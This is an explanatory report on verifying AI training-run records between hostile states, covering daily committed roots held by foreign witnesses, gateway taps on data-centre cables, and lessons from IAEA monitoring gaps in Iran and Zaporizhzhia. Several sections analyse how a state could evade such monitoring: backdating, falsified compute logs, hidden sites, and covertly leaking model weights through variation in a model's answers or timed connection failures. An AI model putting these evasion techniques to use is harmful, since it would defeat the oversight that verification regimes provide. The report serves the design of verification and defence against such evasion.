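| Wright's documents | Things newer than the claimed date, and records held by others | Use old software and stay offline |

A rule that only outside stamps count would have stopped all of these forgeries, because an honest authority won't issue a stamp for a past date. But the rule is fair only if people know about it when they make their records. Few people had their notes timestamped in 2007, so the lack of a stamp on Wright's papers proved nothing against him. If two governments want missing stamps to count as evidence, they must agree on the rule, and on where to send the digests, before the training run starts.

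## What a state that runs its own infrastructure can still forge

A state that controls its laboratories, clocks, networks and companies can backdate almost any record if the digests stay within its own institutions. Once a few independent holders abroad have the digests, it can hardly backdate anything. But it can still write a false record on the day it is dated or leave work out of the record.

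### Backdating after the event

Suppose the operator in the running example trained on 16,000 chips, and a year later the state wants to show that the operator never used more than 9,000. The state has someone write a new compute log for day 12 and then needs evidence that the log is a year old. If only domestic witnesses received the original root, the state can order all of them to produce records with last year's date, including the time-stamping authority, the public log and its cosigners, the newspaper, the libraries and the companies behind a national blockchain. A foreign verifier who checks these records will find that they all agree, because one government arranged them. Adding more domestic witnesses makes more work for the state but doesn't stop it, because it can give them the same order.

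Now suppose a foreign archive also received the operator's root every evening. The new log gives a different root for day 12, and if each day's tree includes the previous day's root, every later root changes too. The state would have to replace 79 of the archive's 90 roots or find a collision in SHA-256. Rewriting the Bitcoin blockchain wouldn't help, because that wouldn't change the archive's copy.

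The archive's copy stops the forgery only if the hash function is still sound, the archive recorded the arrival times by its own clock, and the verifier trusts the archive. The roots must also form a single numbered series. Otherwise the state could have sent roots for several versions of its records at the time and can now reveal the version that suits it.

The state can still deny that it sent the roots. The operator should therefore sign each one, so that the archive can't have invented it, and the archive should return a signed receipt. The state may then claim that someone stole the operator's signing key. That would be believable for one strange root, but much less so for ninety that arrived at the same minute every evening while the operator held the receipts and never complained.

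If the rival government holds the archive, it can trust the roots because it knows it hasn't altered them. Nobody else can be sure of them, because the rival could lie about when a root arrived or hide a root that helps the operator, even though it can't forge the operator's signature. If third countries may have to judge the record, it needs holders who belong to neither side.

### Bribery, hacking and stolen keys

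It is hard to know which holders a state can't corrupt, even if they are based in a neutral country. *The Washington Post* reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to over a hundred governments, and had rigged the machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages.

A verifier should therefore expect some holders to fail. To backdate a record, the state has to corrupt every holder the verifier might ask, since one honest copy is enough to expose the forgery. If the state has an independent one-in-five chance of corrupting each one, it corrupts all of them about once in 125 attempts when there are three holders, and about once in 3,000 when there are five. Its chances are much better if the holders share a government, an owner or a software supplier.

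A state that only wants to create doubt would gain little by bribing one archivist. A false root for day 12 is worthless without the operator's signature. If the operator did sign it, it shows that the operator signed two different roots for the same day, which counts against the state. The archivist could more usefully lose the roots or misreport when they arrived, but the other holders can contradict the archivist in either case.

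Hackers can change or delete files in several archives at once, but the ninety roots are easy to keep on paper because they come to only 5,760 hexadecimal characters, about two typed pages. If each archive prints the day's root every evening and locks the page away, a hacker who gets in later can't reach it. To falsify the page for day 12, the hacker would have to change the root before anyone printed it, so the state would need to know that evening what it would want to hide a year later.

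Stealing a signing key works differently, because the thief adds false evidence and leaves the true evidence in place. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses this problem in Sello, a system that records the actions of AI agents. Each outside service that an agent calls signs a receipt of the call and enters it in a public log with witnesses. A thief with a service's key can write any date into a receipt. Once a key has been revoked, Sello therefore ignores the dates in receipts signed with it and accepts only receipts that entered the log before the revocation.

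This rule stops a thief from using a revoked key to create backdated receipts, provided that the log's clock is accurate and its witnesses are honest. It doesn't catch false receipts that entered the log after the theft but before anyone discovered the key was stolen. A state that steals keys to use in a future dispute has a strong reason to hide the theft.

A second root for day 12, signed with stolen keys, would conflict with the archives' copies of the first. A forgery would be harder to detect if the state invented a second data centre and gave it ninety backdated roots, because no genuine roots would exist to contradict them. Verifiers should therefore reject any series that its operator didn't register when the series began.

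### False records stamped on the day

A state can forge a record without stealing any keys if it plans the lie in advance. Suppose that on day 12 an operator is running 16,000 chips but writes 9,000 into its log and sends off the root that evening. A foreign authority timestamps the root, ten foreign witnesses cosign the log that contains it, and a newspaper prints a value that covers it. All of them correctly confirm the date, so years later the false log has the same proof of age as an honest one. More witnesses or a stronger hash function would not change this. The witnesses make lying harder only because the state has to choose the false number by the evening of day 12 and can't revise it afterwards.

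Arms-control engineers met this problem in the early 1970s, when the United States was preparing for a possible ban on all nuclear tests. To detect secret underground explosions, it wanted seismic stations on Soviet territory, where the host would control everything around the instruments. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988) why neither side would accept the obvious designs. The host had to be able to read every message, or the Americans could have sent home other intelligence with the readings. The Americans had to be sure that the host couldn't forge a message.

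In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings in plain form, followed by a short code computed from all of them with a secret key. The host could read the data at once but couldn't compute the right code for altered data. Later the monitor would hand over the key, and the host could check that the code contained only the result of the agreed calculation. If each short block of data had its own key, the host would wait for the key only about as long as a signal takes to travel to the other side and back by satellite.

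Public-key cryptography let the host check messages without waiting. The Americans would put a signing key at the bottom of a borehole with the seismic sensors, in a package that would destroy the key if anyone tampered with it. Each message would include the station's identity, the date, the time and a message number. The host would hold the matching public key, so it could check each message before letting it out but couldn't sign one itself.

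But the Americans knew their own signing key, so the Soviet side could dismiss an incriminating message as an American forgery, and a third country couldn't tell who was right. Simmons's solution was to send the data through several signing devices in turn, with the host, the monitor and a third party each building one. Each would keep its signing key secret and share the key for checking signatures. A forger would then need all the secret keys, so the host couldn't discredit the record by publishing its own. Even if everyone else conspired against the monitor, it would still know which messages were genuine, although it could no longer persuade anyone.

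Simmons presented this as a complete solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), because each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. But he assumes that a working system for collecting the data exists and can be deceived only by manipulating the data, for example by altering a message or resending an old one.

Sandia says it fielded an unattended seismic station for use inside another country in under 18 months, during talks in the late 1970s on limiting underground tests. For the worldwide network that monitors the 1996 test ban treaty, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures at every critical station. *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* added that stations should keep their recent data for a time,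 and that national data centres should be able to stand in for the international one. These measures can prevent data loss when a connection fails.

Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the practice. The equipment is in a locked vault or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's state. The international data centre excludes data with an invalid signature from event detection. Analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those of the rest of the network.

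Simmons's assumption suits a seismometer much better than a compute log. A seismometer's readings come from the ground, not from the host, and a large explosion also shakes instruments in other countries. A training run leaves no comparable trace abroad. If the operator's own software counts the chips, the operator can falsify the count before it is signed, and even a signing device at the bottom of a borehole would then sign the false count.

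### What a consistent false record costs

How hard a record is to forge depends on what the verifier will check. A state can easily invent a log entry, but a forged checkpoint has to match the result if the verifier reruns the training that supposedly produced it.

The operator also can't pair its true checkpoints with a false log. A verifier who reruns an hour of the training learns how much computation that hour contains. If 16,000 chips did the work, 9,000 chips of the same kind would have needed nearly 1.8 hours to do it, and 160 days for the whole run. The state would have to actually train a smaller model as a decoy alongside the true one. On 1,000 chips, the decoy would use about 6% as many chip-days as the real run.

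The decoy leaves 15,000 chips unaccounted for. The operator can log them as idle, but an inspector or a power meter could reveal that they are in use. It can also log invented work for them, but the verifier may ask to rerun it. Producing work that passes a rerun takes roughly as much chip time as is logged for it, so the cover story would use up the capacity that the state was trying to hide.

The state can easily hide only a small share of falsified hours. If it falsifies 1% of the hours and the verifier reruns 29 of them rather than 300, the state escapes detection about three times out of four. On 16,000 chips, falsifying 1% of the hours over 90 days frees as much capacity as 160 chips provide in that time.

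Some falsifications pass any number of reruns. For example, an operator can claim that its software is slower than it is. If the chips reach 40% of their top speed but the operator logs 30%, the declared training takes only three quarters of the logged time, and a rerun still produces the right weights. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a given cluster could reach on a given task among the problems that need more research.

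An operator can also invent breakdowns. An honest run would stop about 700 times and lose an average of half an hour of work each time, for a total of about 350 of its 2,160 hours. The lost work never reached a checkpoint, so the log is the only record of it. If half of the stops were invented, the operator could use 8% of the chip time for something else. The fake stops would be hard to spot, since an honest record might also show 700 stops.

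The false record also has to pass tests that nobody has invented yet. The state fixes the record in 2026, but a verifier in 2036 can examine the stored checkpoints with any method available by then. Choi and colleagues' test for the order of the training data, for example, was new in 2023. Later tests matter little, however, if the state can plausibly say that the war destroyed most of the checkpoints.

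Forgers also risk exposure by the engineers who ran the real training. These engineers know that the record is false, and some may defect or talk after the war. Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, which are largely independent ways of checking compliance. Three of them are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work. They think these three could be ready sooner than technical methods, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

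This suggests that a state could easily hide a few per cent of the time on its declared chips, but would find it hard to disguise a large run on them. A state that wants to conceal more has an easier method that involves no false entries.

### Work that never enters the record

The operator can commit honestly to a run on 9,000 chips and say nothing about the other 7,000. The digests will still match, the dates will be correct and every rerun will pass.

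Figuera distinguishes the integrity of each receipt from the completeness of the set. An inclusion proof establishes only integrity, because a log's operator may not return every receipt that matches a search. If the operator holds twenty matching receipts and returns only ten, those ten will still pass every check.

He describes three ways to close this gap. The log's operator can sign a statement that its answer was complete when the log had a certain size, which makes a later contradiction provable. The reader can download the entire log and search it. Or the services can send every receipt to several logs, so that hiding one would require all the operators to cooperate. Sello's first version includes none of these.

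Even a complete answer covers only receipts that someone made. If an agent never calls an outside service, there are no receipts, and the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or worked out of sight. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it the most fundamental limitation of his approach. He mentions regular "heartbeat" receipts as a possible remedy but doesn't specify them. The daily root in the running example already works as a heartbeat. If the number for day 40 never arrives, the gap is visible in the foreign archives, and a missing hour is visible because each hour has a fixed place in the tree. But a second cluster that never had a series can go unnoticed, because it leaves no gap in the first cluster's series.

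Sello relies on an old principle that whoever records an event should have been present but should not answer to the person whose conduct is in question. Figuera compares it to the witnesses who put their seals on clay contracts in Mesopotamia. His design assumes at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. A state's data centre may deal with nobody independent, since the power company, the telephone company and the customers may all take orders from the state. The verifier then has to install its own witness at a point the work must pass through.

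### Recording at the data centre's cables

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a Secure Gateway Device on the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world. The device sits behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, and everything that enters or leaves the data centre passes through it.

1. One part of the device overwrites the fields in each packet of data that could carry a hidden message. It replaces port numbers, for example, with random values from the two sides' coin-flip protocol, and sets padding to zero.
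2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the pauses between them can't carry a message either.
3. Another part hashes the contents of the packets in groups.
4. The digests travel to the verifier on a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which simply divides the light, gives the prover a copy, so the prover can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. Both sides note the time when a digest arrives.

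Splitters let each side watch the other's equipment without touching it, so neither has to trust a chip that the other could have altered. Cankaya and colleagues justify this by citing a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They suggest building the device from chips whose circuits the owner sets after delivery, because a saboteur at the factory couldn't know those circuits in advance.

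The device produces a digest of any traffic through the cables, declared or not, so a prover that sent undeclared traffic must reveal it when challenged or fail to answer. The prover also can't record a false version at the time, since the digest comes from the traffic itself. As with Simmons's seismic station, the verifier doesn't have to believe what the host writes.

But the protection covers only traffic entering or leaving the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device mainly for data centres that serve a language model to outside users, whereas a training run exchanges little data with the outside. In the running example, the device would record the training data going in and the finished model coming out, but not the 2,160 checkpoints or the compute log, which stay inside. The researchers say that the device doesn't directly prevent secret work, only the removal of its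 results, and that they are working on taps for the data centre's internal network.

An operator can also send results out secretly. A model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and the operator can use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing a replay check. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips that did nothing but answer users could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Replaying the answers exactly could push this leak towards zero. The operator can also choose when a connection "fails", which lets it send roughly a thousand bits a day, about the length of a text message. That is too little to send out a model but enough for the answer to an important question.

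The larger weakness is physical, because the design assumes that no other connection exists. Cankaya and colleagues name radio signals, power lines and even heat as ways around the device, and they leave guarding the building to others. They also say the whole system still needs testing. A simulation of the packet-cleaning software handled about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than a single typical link at a data centre's edge. The separate parts exist as fast commercial hardware, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of similar taps to record trades. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

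If only the two rivals hold the digests, a third country would have to take one side's word for when they arrived. The early seismic messages had the same defect. Simmons's remedy is easy to apply here, because another splitter on the same fibre could feed a recorder that belongs to a neutral archive.

### What other proposals make of an untrusted state's records

The main reports of 2024 and 2025 on verifying AI agreements don't take the prover's word for its records either. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheaters are well-resourced states, and would check the data centre's registry of chip activity by rerunning some of the work. This requires a facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which they call "a tall order". They expect that on-site inspectors can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet.

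They also suggest making the record less important by having inspectors connect the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they would be nearly useless for a large training run, so a false log could conceal much less. This works only if the state accepts the restriction and lets someone check the wiring.

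To find undeclared work elsewhere, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. Some training methods spread a run over many sites, so several clusters of around 5,000 chips could together do the work of one large data centre. Even fairly small sites may therefore need monitoring.

In 2025, Harack and others at Oxford proposed surrounding a computing cluster with a "digital perimeter" that commits to the traffic crossing it. Cankaya and colleagues say their work builds partly on this idea and on the network taps that Baker and colleagues describe.

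Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, set out the widest range of evidence. Besides the three layers that depend on people, they propose security features built into the chips, taps on the connections between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a state that defeated one would still face five. But they expect that states will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. Their report is a working paper that had not been peer reviewed.

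All of these proposals require some access to the prover's territory. Storing digests with foreign holders requires none, but it supports a much narrower claim.

### Which witness stops which attack

All the witnesses in the table except the tap are abroad and independent of the state. A domestic witness under the state's orders stops none of these attacks.

| Attack | Foreign time-stamping authority | Foreign cosigners of a public log | Numbered series in foreign archives or print | Bitcoin | Tap on the data centre's cables |
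|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdating after the event | Stops it while the key is safe | Stop it while enough keys are safe | Stops it if one honest copy survives | Stops it unless the state has most of the mining power | Stops it for traffic, if the verifier kept the digests |
| Backdating with stolen foreign keys | No | No, unless someone else kept the cosignatures | Stops it | Stops it, as there is no key to steal | Stops it for traffic |
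| Many prepared versions | No | Only if the log has one numbered place a day | Stops it if holders accept one root per number and compare | No, unless the roots come from one known account | Stops it for traffic |
| A split view of a log | No | Stop it with a large enough quorum | Stops it if holders compare | Only if all readers check the same anchored root | Not needed, as the verifier receives the digests directly |
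| A false record stamped on the day | No | No | No | No | Only where the record concerns traffic |
| Omission at a declared site | No | No | Shows missing days and hours | No | Shows undeclared traffic, if no other connection exists |
| Work at a hidden site | No | No | No | No | No |

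## Setting up witnesses between hostile states

A state that wants its enemies to believe its records later has to recruit foreign witnesses while it is still making those records. The arrangement below illustrates how State A, which runs the data centre, and its enemy, State B, might do this for the training run in the running example. Negotiators could change any of the numbers.

### Nine holders and a daily message

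Before the run begins, and preferably before any war, A and B agree on nine holders for A's daily roots:

- B's own archive
- two states that A picks and two that B picks
- four common holders that both sides accept, namely three neutral states and an international body

Every evening they follow the same routine.

1. At 20:00 A sends each holder the facility's code, the number of the day, the day's root under two hash functions, and a signature. The message takes 134 bytes, or 268 characters if someone has to write it out.
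2. Each holder checks the signature and the number, notes the time on its own clock, prints the message and returns a signed receipt.
3. At midnight the holders send one another the roots they have received. If two holders have different roots for the same day, A's own signatures show that it cheated.
4. The international body puts the day's messages and receipts into a small Merkle tree and anchors its root in Bitcoin. Once a week it also prints a value covering the whole week in two newspapers from different countries.

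A verifier accepts a root's date if five holders signed receipts and either Bitcoin or a newspaper confirms them. The verifier uses the fifth-earliest time on the receipts, so B's side can't shift the date by claiming a root came late. The international body does the anchoring because A may lose its connection, and another holder takes over if the body can't.

The holders would need to run their own equipment. Google warns that its test witnesses may disappear, lose their data or change their keys without notice, and offers its more stable witnesses only on a best-effort basis.

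### Why five receipts

Each side can expect help from the holders it picked. A's two friends might sign receipts with false dates. B's archive and B's two friends might refuse to sign receipts for genuine roots, leaving A unable to prove its dates. B might also steal A's signing key and try to plant a false root under A's name. The table shows how much depends on the four common holders if both groups of friends are completely loyal.

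| Receipts required out of 9 | Common holders A must corrupt to backdate a root | Common holders B must corrupt to plant a root | Other holders that can be out of reach if B's side refuses to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | None |
| 7 | Impossible without B's side | 4 | B's side can block the series alone |

Requiring six receipts would protect better against forgery, but B's refusal and a single cut cable could then together leave an honest root without a date. Five seems the better choice in a war, when holders are more likely to lose contact than to turn corrupt. If A had an independent one-in-five chance of corrupting each common holder, it would corrupt three or more of them about once in 37 attempts. It would still need a Bitcoin block or a newspaper with the right date.

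Because A needs receipts from only five of the nine holders, one dishonest holder is enough for A to collect valid receipts for two different roots. The nightly exchange is meant to catch this. If war interrupts it, the holders can compare their printed copies afterwards.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that a third party trusted by all sides can be hard to find. A mixed group of witnesses removes that need, but its members must be independent of one another in practice. Two neutral states that depend on the same ally for their defence should count as one member.

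### Whom the rival can convince

B's own archive would prove the dates to B, but not to a country that doubts B's word. Signed receipts help both sides convince outsiders. If A signed the root and B signed the receipt, an outsider can reasonably accept the date, since neither enemy had a reason to help the other lie.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Once A and B make peace, they may both want to hide something from everyone else, and together they could sign a false history. B can also withhold a receipt on days when it would help A, leaving A without evidence that it sent its root. This is the main reason for including holders that B doesn't control.

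Suppose a country that took no part is asked in 2036 to judge a dispute over day 12. It can ask a holder that A picked and a holder that B picked whether they received the same root at about the same time, so it doesn't have to believe either government. If only one side's friends hold a root for that day, the country should treat the day as undated.

The same country may also want to know whether an opened log matches the root. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Cankaya proposes three separate sets of machines inside the prover's own data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same files in sealed surroundings, and a result leaves only if all three sets produce it. The neutral country could then rely on its own machines without its officials seeing the log.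 Neither design would work during the fighting, but logs can be checked against the roots after a ceasefire.

### What the messages reveal and cost

The secret random values keep the roots from revealing anything about the records, but the pattern of messages can still reveal information. If A's roots stop an hour after an air raid, B learns that the raid hit something important. A should therefore send the roots from an office far from the data centre and keep to the schedule even if the data centre has been destroyed. On such a day the tree would contain only entries marked as empty.

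Registration is also sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that basic facts such as a site's location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information. A can register each site under a code, with a digest of its coordinates, chip count and a random value, and reveal those values after the war. It could register ten codes for seven sites to hide how many it has. The verifier must then check the values behind all ten codes, because A might have given one site two codes and two histories.

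Cost is a minor problem. The table assumes that a clerk reads the message to each of the nine holders by satellite call, at $2 a minute, and that each newspaper notice costs $1,000.

| Channel | Cost over 90 days | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Almost nothing | Seconds | Either side can cut it |
| Satellite phone | About $3,600 | Minutes | Others can locate the caller |
| Shortwave radio | Little, if A already has a transmitter | Minutes | Jamming, and others can locate the transmitter |
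| Paper handed to neutral embassies | A clerk's time | Same day in the capital, longer abroad | Embassies may close |
| Bitcoin, through a holder | Free, or a small fee | Hours | Someone abroad must already have the root |
| Two newspapers, weekly | About $26,000 | Up to a week | Someone abroad must already have the root |

If checking the messages takes each holder 15 minutes a day, the nine holders spend about 200 hours in total. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs about $69 million. By comparison, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for building verification into AI hardware start at tens of millions of dollars and two years, while the most pessimistic experts think it can't be done.

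### When contact breaks

Loss of contact is the likeliest failure in a war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the UN's nuclear inspectorate told its board that its emergency centre was working with "limitations in communications caused by the conflict" (IAEA (2026)). The two sides should therefore agree on rules for silence in advance:

1. Any agreed channel counts. A root is on time if five holders receive it within 24 hours, whether by internet, satellite, radio or paper.
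2. A late root takes the date of its arrival, whatever the reason for the delay.
3. A goes on building a root every day while it is cut off, and each tree contains the previous day's root. The first root to get through then fixes all the missing days at once.
4. A also hands each root on paper to neutral embassies in its capital. They stamp it with their own date and send a copy home by diplomatic bag, which international law forbids the host to open.
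5. Within a week of regaining contact, A reports when each channel failed, why, and which files it lost. It does so before the verifier draws any entries for checking.
6. Three silent days in 90 need no further explanation. More than that starts an inquiry, whose steps the two sides have already agreed.

The last rule responds to what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. The verifier can't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating or a technical fault. If the verifier treats every fault as a violation, the agreement soon collapses. Cankaya wants tests that identify the usual faults beforehand and a procedure that requires more disclosure at each stage until the cause is clear, but he leaves the details open. He also proposes an agreed limit on faults in the checking equipment, and the idea of a budget for silent days comes from that proposal.

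Using several kinds of channel weakens most excuses for silence. If four channels each failed independently on one day in ten, all four would fail together on one day in 10,000, and an honest A would have less than a 1% chance of a silent day during the run. But failures in a war aren't independent, because one bomb can destroy both the office and its antenna. A should keep a second office in another city, and the holders should test every channel daily, even when the internet is working. Washington and Moscow also regularly sent test messages over the hotline they set up in 1963.

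Outsiders can also investigate a silence. Public archives record which of the world's networks could be reached at any time, so they would show whether A's internet had failed, but not who had switched it off. A government can cause the failure itself, as Iran's did when it shut down nearly the whole country's connection during protests in November 2019. A better test is whether other messages left the country that day. If A's foreign ministry sent statements abroad, or a foreign embassy in the capital telephoned home, A could have sent 268 characters as well.

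B could cause the silence itself by jamming A's radio, then accuse A of hiding something. Days lost to jamming shouldn't count against A's budget, but records from those days still lack a proven date, because the evidence is missing whoever caused the gap. If B sends its own roots through the same channels, it has a reason not to jam them.

### What a gap leaves open

For round numbers, take a run slightly larger than the one in the example, with 20,000 chips for 90 days. It uses 1.8 million chip-days. In the worst case, no root left the country before contact broke, so A can replace the whole run. To train a different model of the same size during a silence of *g* days, it needs

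chips = 1,800,000 / *g*

which gives 600,000 chips for a silence of 3 days, 60,000 for 30 days and 20,000 for 90 days.

The formula assumes that A's spare chips are idle and as fast as the original ones, that nothing breaks down, and that three times as many chips train a model three times as fast. The last assumption makes the forgery look easier than it is, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so A can't compute all the steps at once. If each step took 20 seconds, the original run had 388,800 steps. A would have to finish each one in under 7 seconds to forge the run in 30 days, or in about two thirds of a second to forge it in 3 days. Larger clusters also lose more time passing data between chips. If only 70% of the capacity beyond the original 20,000 chips were useful, the 30-day forgery would take about 77,000 chips. A state with one idle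 data centre of 100,000 chips might manage that, but it could hardly manage the 3-day forgery.

A smaller lie needs far fewer chips. The decoy from the last section, a model trained on 1,000 chips for 90 days, takes 90,000 chip-days. State A could produce it in a 30-day silence with 3,000 chips, or in a 3-day silence with 30,000, if training can be sped up that much.

The roots that arrived before the silence limit A much more tightly, because A can rewrite only the missing days and has to start any new version from the last committed checkpoint. But A doesn't have to train any faster. It can train a second version alongside the first on another 20,000 chips and choose between them when contact returns.

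| Gap in the series | Chip-days without a dated record | What A can still change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 60,000 (3% of the run) | Three days of logs and settings, and 72 hourly checkpoints if it has the spare chips |
| 30 days | 600,000 (33%) | A third of the run, including what the model learned in that time |
| 90 days | 1.8 million (100%) | Everything, including whether the run took place |

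Rerunning part of the late records can show that they describe real training, but not that the training took place on the stated days.

A can also use the silence for secret work and say afterwards that the chips stood idle. Whether this matters depends on what the treaty forbids. If the limit were one million chip-days per model, 20,000 chips would need 50 days to break it, so a 30-day gap at this site couldn't hide a forbidden run by itself. With 60,000 chips, 17 days would be enough. The verifier should add up the chips at every site that fell silent at the same time and allow for the possibility that A started from an existing model, which takes less work than training a new one. These calculations also require a reliable count of A's chips, which the roots can't provide.

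### Nuclear inspectors in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has experienced what it calls a "loss of continuity of knowledge". Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* defines this as a break in monitoring so long that inspectors can no longer verify where material went, how it was stored or what condition it is in.

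Monitoring in Iran broke down in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring it had accepted in its 2015 nuclear deal. Agency cameras went on filming in the workshops that build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 the Agency's board criticised Iran, which then removed 27 cameras. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, said he had three or four weeks to restore the monitoring, after which the Agency would be unable to reconstruct what had happened.

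Nobody restored it in time. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA says it can't give any information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges, because inspectors have had no access to the workshops since February 2021. The recordings that Iran kept were no use to anyone else. Roots that a state stores only on its own territory would have the same defect.

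A second gap opened on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and inspections stopped at once. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the Agency had been inspecting Iranian sites almost daily until then. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. It estimated that on the day of the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. A year later it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Some inspections of undamaged sites resumed in autumn 2025, but in its report on 13 November 2026 the Agency still could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing.

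The Agency has no earlier observation of one Iranian plant. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* reports that Iran declared the enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. In the arrangement with A and B, there would likewise be no earlier observation of a data centre that nobody had registered before the war.

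Satellite images are a poor substitute. They showed the Agency regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

The two sides also disagree about who is to blame. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes the reply of Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, that the loss of continuity "has a cause", meaning the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks opened the gap, and Iran's refusal of access has kept it open. The rules above treat a missing day as undated whoever caused it, because settling who is to blame wouldn't show where the uranium is.

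The outage report in rule 5 also has a precedent. Iran's agreement with the Agency requires a "special report" on its nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Iran replied that any cooperation depended on its Supreme National Security Council. It now says talks on restarting inspections can't resume while the American president threatens further attacks, The Times of Israel reports in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. A duty to explain a gap therefore does little unless the holders have agreed how to treat a refusal.

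### Zaporizhzhia

An interruption can also be short, as at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Russian troops seized the plant in March 2022, and within days the Agency stopped receiving data from its monitoring equipment there. The link was restored but failed again on 30 May for nearly two weeks. The interruption did not become a standoff like the one in Iran. The Agency and the Ukrainian operator both wanted the link restored, and the Agency has kept its own staff at the plant since September 2022.

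The plant's power supply shows how war can destroy fallback channels. According to the Turkish news report *UAEA Genel Direktörü Grossi, İran nükleer programında müzakerelere dönüş çağrısı yaptı*, the plant had ten outside power lines before the war and now has one. On 8 November 2026 it lost all outside power for the 27th time. Crews have repaired lines under eight local ceasefires, but fighting has since destroyed the latest repairs. Enemies can evidently agree to protect a narrow technical service, but a system that starts a war with four channels may have only one by the end.

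### Where the comparison fails

An unbroken series of daily roots is much weaker evidence than an unbroken series of inspections, because inspectors measure the uranium themselves, whereas a root only commits A to what it chose to write down.

Uranium also lasts, so if inspectors return to Iran, they can weigh what they find and compare it with the 440.9 kilograms. Chip-days leave no such stock, and A can copy a finished model in minutes and hide it on a few disks. A gap in the record of computing may therefore be harder to repair.

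On the other hand, A can send its roots without admitting any foreigners. Najafi objected that Iran was being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its sites and unrestricted access to them. That objection applies much less to a 268-character message that reveals no location. But A could still have a political motive to stop sending. On 20 November 2025 the Agency's board passed a resolution on Iran, and the same day Iran cancelled the inspection procedures it had agreed with the Agency in Cairo ten weeks earlier. If A stopped sending its roots in protest, no fallback channel would help, and the holders could only record the missing numbers.
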